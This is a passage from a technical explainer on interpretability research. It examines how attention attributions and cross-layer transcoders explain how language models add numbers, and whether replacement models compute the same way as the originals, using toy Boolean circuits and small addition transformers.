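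They also found that a single head in GPT-2 Small, which identifies who receives something in sentences like "John gave the bottle to", gets very different signals depending on the order of the names. Similarly, the same heads in Llama-3-8B carry operands in A+B+C and A+B−C, but they may use different signals to find them.

A head can attend to a number because of its position as well as its content. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their tokens' positions. The same two features can then give different scores at different distances, and part of the score comes from information that is not in the residual stream. In "36+59=" the second number comes directly before "=", so a head could pick it out by distance alone. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for plain attention and leave the role of position in their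 own examples to future work. Franco and colleagues build the rotations into the vectors before they analyse them. This gives the correct scores, but one would still have to vary the spacing of the sum to tell whether a head depends on the distance or on the plus sign.

### Many heads for one job, and many jobs for one head

To test their account of how Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues scaled the features for names of aunts and uncles only where certain heads used them as keys. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is strong evidence for the account, but they had to change between 3% and 10% of all the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over. If operand heads do the same, the QK attribution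 of any one of them would be correct, but removing what it identifies might not change the sum.

The routing may also be spread across heads, making each one hard to understand alone. Jermyn and colleagues compared their multi-token transcoders with a version that restricted each feature to a single head. The restricted version needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which they took as moderate evidence that features are spread across heads. Luger and colleagues, from the same company, still suspected this in 2026 but said they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

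One can also train the model to use fewer heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with GPT-2 and reports that explaining 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in the ordinary model. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained model, which may route information differently from the original.

The opposite problem is a head with several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues describe one in Haiku that connects line breaks, the parts of long words and the parts of years. Haiku splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests a rule for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested each year individually, they found strong attention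 only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

That example doesn't involve addition, but a similar gap could easily occur in the routing of operands. A QK attribution for 36+59 might show a general number feature on the key side without explaining why the head fails to attend to some numbers. Researchers could avoid this by plotting the attention weight from "=" to each operand for all 10,000 sums, as Ameisen and colleagues did for feature activity.

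### What puts the features there

Explaining an attention score with features leaves the features themselves to be explained. In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. Moving these features to another option changed Haiku's answer. When the researchers tried to find out what produces these features on the correct answer, 1945, error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

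The same could happen in a prompt that defines a=36, b=59 and c=12 and asks for a+b. A QK attribution might show that the head attends to 59 because of a feature for "number the question asks about". That would explain the attention weight but not how the model came to activate this feature on 59 and not on 12, which is the interesting part.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, offer a way to study such a choice without an autoencoder. They collect many query vectors $\mathbf{q}$ from a head, together with key vectors $\mathbf{k}$ that either match the query in some chosen respect (+) or do not (−), and calculate

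$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^T \mid +\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^T \mid -\right]$$

If everything else is equal on average, the difference contains only the interactions that depend on the match. Its singular vectors then give the directions on each side that encode the property.

Lee and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct, with prompts that list nine objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds an object such as the jam. They studied two ways to find the box, by the jam's position in the list and by the word "jam" itself, each with its own set of directions. Swapping both sets between two boxes moved most of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, while swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The method can also split each attention score into a part from the position,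 a part from the word and an unexplained remainder.

A variable in a sum is much like an object in a box, so the method could be applied to the prompt with a, b and c. The matching keys would come from numbers whose letter is in the question, and the non-matching keys from numbers whose letter is not. The result would show whether the head finds 59 by its letter, its place in the list or something else. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the paper's language-model tests used categories and boxes. Researchers must also decide beforehand which properties to look for, so an unexpected cue would end up in the unexplained remainder.

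### Attention nodes for a sum

Another approach is to replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Multi-token transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they cannot explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues therefore also tried to rebuild each pattern from matched pairs of query-side and key-side features. With the simplest kind of pair, they could not reproduce the patterns accurately using a reasonably small number of features, and nearly all of what they did reproduce came from about a thousand induction features.

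In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a large set of attention units of which few are active at a time, to imitate an attention layer. They found units specific to arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, which brings Lorsa closer to the operand problem than the other methods. But their example of tracing the feature pairs behind attention scores was induction in a two-layer model.

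Lorsa units learn their own QK circuits, so tracing their attention scores explains why a unit in the replacement model attends to 59. The original heads may attend there for a different reason. Transcoder features likewise may not compute their outputs the way the original MLPs do.

Since April 2026, anyone can use Neuronpedia to make graphs of the open model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features, which are Lorsa units. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that each unit comes with a list of the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention. Their example is the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph for 36+59 would be a natural next step, although it would also have to show how Qwen aligns the separate digits.

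## Whether the replacement model adds by the same steps as the original

Even if every error node in the graph for 36+59 were zero, the transcoder's features might reproduce Haiku's MLP outputs by different steps than Haiku uses. Low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness.

### Matching outputs, different mechanisms

A replacement model could reach the same answer as the original by different steps, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Olah (2025) makes this comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* and also uses it to explain why the problem is limited. Two sorting algorithms that had to produce the same half-sorted list after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Similarly, a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which leaves it much less freedom than a network that only has to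 imitate the final answer.

Even a single layer leaves some freedom, however. Olah's toy model turns each of its inputs into its absolute value, using two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned features that match the toy model's ReLU neurons. Olah then made one input, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole input, although the toy model processes it the same way as any other. Memorizing a frequent input lowers the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three.

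With invented weights, such a feature might add up the first three inputs, subtract 2 and write the result to the first three outputs. On (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), with no error. If the third input falls to 0.9, the toy model gives (1, 1, 0.9), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph would show the third input as a cause of all three outputs.

Olah suggests training the transcoder to also match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. He calls the note very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, where some small effects of inputs on outputs are by-products of neurons serving several functions.

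Text contains some sums, such as 2+2, far more often than others, so a transcoder might memorize a few that the model works out by a general method. This is less of a worry for the "_6 + _9" feature, which is active on many sums. If the transcoder had broken up a circle into a table of digit pairs that approximated it accurately, Olah would count this as a loss of simplicity. Such a loss makes a mechanism harder to understand without making the description false. The table would be unfaithful if it responded differently from the circle to the same change.

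### What constrained patching can test

To compare mechanisms, researchers have to change something inside the original model and observe the effect. Cross-layer features make this awkward because each one writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the original model computes its layer 3 output partly from its layer 2 output. Changing the layer 2 output then changes the layer 3 output too. If researchers also add the feature's vector at layer 3, they count its effect twice.

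In their experiments on 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which fixes the altered MLP outputs in advance up to a chosen layer.

The drawback is that the experiment nearly always confirms a direct edge in the graph. Suppose a source feature $s$ contributes $A_{s \to t}$ to a target's pre-activation $h_t$, and researchers multiply the source's activation by $M$. If they hold the MLPs fixed up to the target's layer, the new pre-activation is

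$$h'_t = h_t + (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

In an invented example, a feature has a pre-activation of 2.8, of which "ends in 9" supplies 1.0. Reversing the sign of "ends in 9" lowers the pre-activation to 2.8 − 2.0 = 0.8. This result follows from the calculation that produced the edge if the attention patterns and normalization denominators also stay the same, so even a random transcoder would pass this test.

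The effects further downstream are therefore the real test. On 36+59, suppressing "_9" was almost certain to lower "_6 + _9", but it was less certain to affect Haiku's answer, because Haiku's own later MLPs had to pass the effect on.

If the last fixed layer is too late, the fixed MLP outputs still include contributions from features that the change should have switched off, which hides the knock-on effects. If it is too early, the suppressed feature's contributions to later layers remain. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act on the answer "DAG" mainly through features in layers 13 and above, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect to shrink once they fixed MLPs beyond that point. As an alternative, they describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range. This captures the knock-on effects there, but only according to the replacement model,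 and its errors can build up.

A graph is more convincing when it predicts an effect that nobody would have guessed from a feature's label. In a 2026 example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, two features both promote the word "green", and one of them connects to later features for the color's hexadecimal code, the notation that web pages use. The researchers therefore expected that feature to matter for the question "What is the hex value of green?", and suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. They correctly predicted an indirect effect, but a single case about colors is little evidence about addition.

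### Why switching a feature off is often not enough

Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their values, not just to zero, and they suspect this is because their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely. Similarly, when they added an inactive feature, they often had to make it much stronger than it normally gets.

A simple calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose the suppressed features carry a share $p$ of the model's signal for the digit 9, and the rest is in error nodes or in features outside the group. Multiplying the features by $M$ leaves a share

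$$r = (1-p) + Mp$$

of the signal. If $p$ is one half, setting the features to zero leaves half the signal, and it takes $M=-1$ to cancel the rest. If $p$ is a third, it takes $M=-2$. So if everything were this simple, the factor needed to remove an effect would show how much of the mechanism the researchers had found.

But a large factor might be necessary for other reasons. Ameisen and colleagues mention that inactive parts of the model could become active and compensate for the damage. Their method also does not change what the feature writes after the last fixed layer. And half the signal may be enough for the right answer, since the answer changes only when another number scores higher.

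Large negative values of $M$ can also put Haiku in an unnatural state. If the group carries nearly the whole signal, reversing it creates a strong signal against 9, which probably never occurs on a normal prompt. Some of Haiku's odd answers, such as 91 after the suppression of "_9", may be reactions to that state. Researchers could test how much of the signal the group carries by lowering $M$ gradually from 1 to −1 on 36+59. If the last digit goes wrong near zero, the group probably carries most of what Haiku needs. If it goes wrong only at −1, much of the signal may be elsewhere, or the model may be compensating.

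### How well the graphs predict changes

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more broadly, on 20 prompts. They switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature's activation changed. Then they compared these changes with the graph's values for the influence between each pair of features across all paths. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers rather than their sizes, was 0.72.

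This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence which others, but weaker evidence about the exact mechanism. The researchers used absolute values, so a feature that rose where the graph predicted a fall could still count in favour of the graph. Some of the pairs are also directly connected, which makes part of the agreement almost automatic, though it is unclear how much this raises the correlation.

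A harder test compares the local replacement model directly with the original. For 18L, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models at a single token by adding a random vector, adding a feature's encoder vector or changing an earlier feature. They then compared the resulting changes in the two models' activations at each later layer. One layer after the disturbance, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

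The two figures fit together. For responses $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of equal length,

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{u}\|^2} = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

which is 0.4 when the cosine is 0.8. The responses would then be equally strong but point about 37 degrees apart. This is only a rough picture, since both figures are averages, but it suggests that most of the disagreement after one layer is about direction.

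Over more layers, the effects of a disturbance in the two models gradually diverge in direction and can become wildly different in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the difference in size. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the denominator, which dampens the effect. Doubling the whole vector, for example, would leave the input to the next MLP unchanged. In the local replacement model the denominator is constant, so the input would double, and later layers could amplify the difference.

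The larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but they did worse on size and appeared slightly worse on direction. So lower reconstruction error did not bring the replacement model's mechanism closer to the original's here, and may have moved it further away. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities and a lower error after one layer, but errors then accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones.

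These results look worse than those of the case studies, in which suppressing features usually had the expected effect, but the case studies tested graphs much less strictly. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features and checked only whether other groups and the answer moved in the expected direction. A graph can pass that test even if many of its individual edges are wrong.

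### Shorter paths and repeated steps

Some of the difference between the two models comes from the design of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which merges repeated steps. On the Copenhagen analogy, this shortened the average path from 3.7 edges with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to 2.3 with the CLT.

Replacing a chain of similar features with a single cross-layer feature is often reasonable. In many models, including 18L, the residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer. Normalization divides by this length, so information that an early layer wrote becomes fainter unless later layers write it again. A chain of seven Copenhagen features may do little more than keep the "Copenhagen" signal strong enough to use, and a single feature that writes to all those layers describes this well.

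But in the PLT graph for the same prompt, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other in turn. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

A similar doubt applies to some edges in the addition graph. Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature promotes answers ending in 5 both directly and through the "sum = _5" features. The direct edge includes everything that "_6 + _9" writes in place of later MLPs. In Haiku, those MLPs may produce the same output by first detecting that the sum ends in 5. The direct edge could therefore reflect a real shortcut in Haiku or a step that the transcoder skips.

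### A Boolean circuit that loses a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests this on a model whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The model takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

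$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 if they are equal. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The result $i$ is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but eight first-layer features produced the whole reconstruction, and no second-layer feature was ever active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final result. The other four detected equal pairs. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table that maps the inputs directly to each output. A PLT trained on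 the same model kept both steps.

Breaking the connection between the layers reveals the difference. With $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, $e$, $g$ and the result are all 1. Setting $e$ to zero before it reaches the second layer changes the toy model's result to 0, but the CLT's result stays at 1 because it does not depend on $e$.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why training the CLT favors the table. The penalty on a feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes vectors of equal length to $N$ layers, the joined vector is only $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as a single one, whereas $N$ separate features would incur $N$ times the penalty of one. The tanh in Ameisen and colleagues' penalty widens the difference. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, leaving out the factor $\lambda$. If it writes equally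 strongly to four layers, the penalty rises only to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, whereas four separate features would have a total penalty of about 3.05.

One proposed fix is to measure the length of each layer's decoder vector separately and add up the lengths, so that writing to four layers counts four times. This might not help much inside a tanh, since $\tanh(4)$ is still just under 1. Letting each feature write to only a few later layers would prevent the longest shortcuts but also make genuine repetition harder to represent.

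The paper describes its evidence from real models as preliminary. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a similarly trained PLT had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, while the PLT's contribution grew steadily over the layers.

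The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the text of the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them made Gemma write "selling" instead, and had the same effect on an invented license. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which suggested that Gemma had memorized the passage.

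Since the verb features had the expected effect in Gemma itself, the CLT probably left out something real here. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and the PLT may have added steps that Gemma does not perform. The toy model is also unusually easy to replace with a table because it has only 16 inputs. For a larger task, a table could need more features than keeping the intermediate steps would.

### What might happen to a carry

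None of these experiments involved a carry, so the following is an inference from the toy model. Suppose a model added 36 and 59 by the school method. One layer would detect that 6+9 is at least 10, and a later layer would add the carried 1 to 3+5 and get 9. A faithful transcoder would have a feature for the carry and a later feature that takes it as input.

A CLT could produce the same outputs without that connection. Some early features could respond to the approximate size of both numbers and write "a number in the nineties" directly into the later layer. The graph would then show an estimate of the sum's size and no carry, as the published graph for 36+59 does. The lack of a carry feature is therefore only weak evidence that Haiku does not carry.

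The interventions are better evidence against a carry from the last-digit features, because researchers ran them in Haiku itself, so a transcoder's preference for shortcuts cannot explain the results. Comparing a CLT graph with a PLT graph of the same sum would also help. If only the PLT graph showed a carry feature, researchers could suppress that feature in the original model and see whether the answer changed from 95 to 85. The only sum for which Ameisen and colleagues list both kinds of 18L graph is "5 + 3 =", which has no carry.

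### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a CLT to a numerical task that researchers had already studied by other methods. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Which years they promote and suppress depends on the starting year, as a comparison requires.

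Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small. Its replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt, picked the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers, and measured which years each feature promoted as the starting year varied across the century. Much of the result agrees with the earlier work. The most influential features promote larger numbers, and many of them are also active before larger numbers in ordinary text. One is active before prices and percentages as well as dates.

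The details match less well:

| Feature's behaviour | Fit with the known neurons |
|---|---|
| Promotes years above about 15 and suppresses those below | Similar for 1711 |
| Promotes mainly years above 60, with little regard to the starting year | Could promote 62 after 1790 |
| Active only for starting years from 6 to 14 | Much narrower |
| Affects the answer only when the starting year is 11 | Resembles a table entry |
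| Promotes small numbers when the starting year is below 27 | Works against the task |

Other features respond more strongly to even numbers after odd ones, or to multiples of 5. Goodfire found no clear counterpart to some of these features in the earlier results.

A sparse model that replaced a general comparison with many special cases would produce narrow features like these, but their narrowness could also come from how the researchers selected them. They used a single prompt, while the 2023 study combined many, and a feature for the year 11 is much more likely to be selected when the prompt contains 1711. They also looked at each feature's effect on the answer in isolation, but a feature that always favours large numbers could be useful together with another that corrects it for late starting years.

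Goodfire compared what the features promote and did not report interventions on them. The replication therefore shows that a CLT can find relevant parts of a known mechanism without much manual work, but not whether those parts interact as they do in GPT-2. Goodfire also noted similarities between these features and the heuristic features in the addition graphs. If the narrow features are an artifact of the transcoder on this task, the lookup table in the addition graph would also need closer examination.

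### Small transformers trained to add

The best ground truth for addition may come from small models trained only to add. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained a two-layer transformer with three attention heads per layer to add five-digit numbers. The model makes at most one mistake in a million sums. They worked out its algorithm and checked the role of each part by replacing that part's output with its average.

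Unlike the published graph for Haiku, this algorithm has explicit carries. For every pair of digits, the model determines whether their sum is at least 10, exactly 9 or lower. A sum of at least 10 always produces a carry. A sum of 9 produces one only if a carry arrives from the right, and a lower sum never does. The model then combines these results:

| Digits in 446+554 | Sum | On its own | With the digits to the right |
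|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 10 | Carry | Carry |
| 4 and 5 (tens) | 9 | Possible carry | Carry |
| 4 and 5 (hundreds) | 9 | Possible carry | Carry |

The result is 1,000. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out the whole chain before writing the first digit.

A CLT might not need the chain. A carry out of the hundreds happens whenever

$$100\,(d_2+d'_2) + 10\,(d_1+d'_1) + (d_0+d'_0) \ge 1000$$

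where $d_2, d_1, d_0$ and $d'_2, d'_1, d'_0$ are the digits of the two numbers. A transcoder feature also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so if all the digits are available at one position, a single feature could in principle replace the entire chain.

The feature could be imprecise and still do well on most data. If it did not depend on the last digits, it could be wrong only when the remaining two-digit numbers add up to exactly 99, which happens in 1% of random sums. The last digits produce a carry in 45% of those cases, so a feature computed as if they never produced one would be wrong on only 0.45% of sums, and its reconstruction error could be very small. Real networks can have gaps like this. An earlier one-layer model by Quirke and Barez was about 99% accurate but failed on sums such as 77778+22222, where the carry has to pass through several digits.

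Such models would allow a direct test of faithfulness. Researchers could train a CLT on ordinary sums without long chains of carries, then check whether it reconstructs the MLP outputs on sums that have them. They could also change a "possible carry" into a definite one inside both the original and the replacement model and check whether the same answer digits change. Training a PLT on the same data would show whether any failure is specific to cross-layer features. Quirke and colleagues found the same algorithm in seven addition models with different seeds and numbers of digits, so the test need not depend on a single network.

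But the comparison would cover only part of the algorithm. Quirke and colleagues locate the carry results for single digit pairs in one model's attention heads, which a CLT does not replace. They propose that the MLPs combine these results, based on what MLPs can do, but have not traced this neuron by neuron, so researchers would first have to establish exactly what the MLPs compute. Even if a CLT passed this test, CLTs might still take shortcuts in Haiku, which reads 36 as one token and learned to add from ordinary text.
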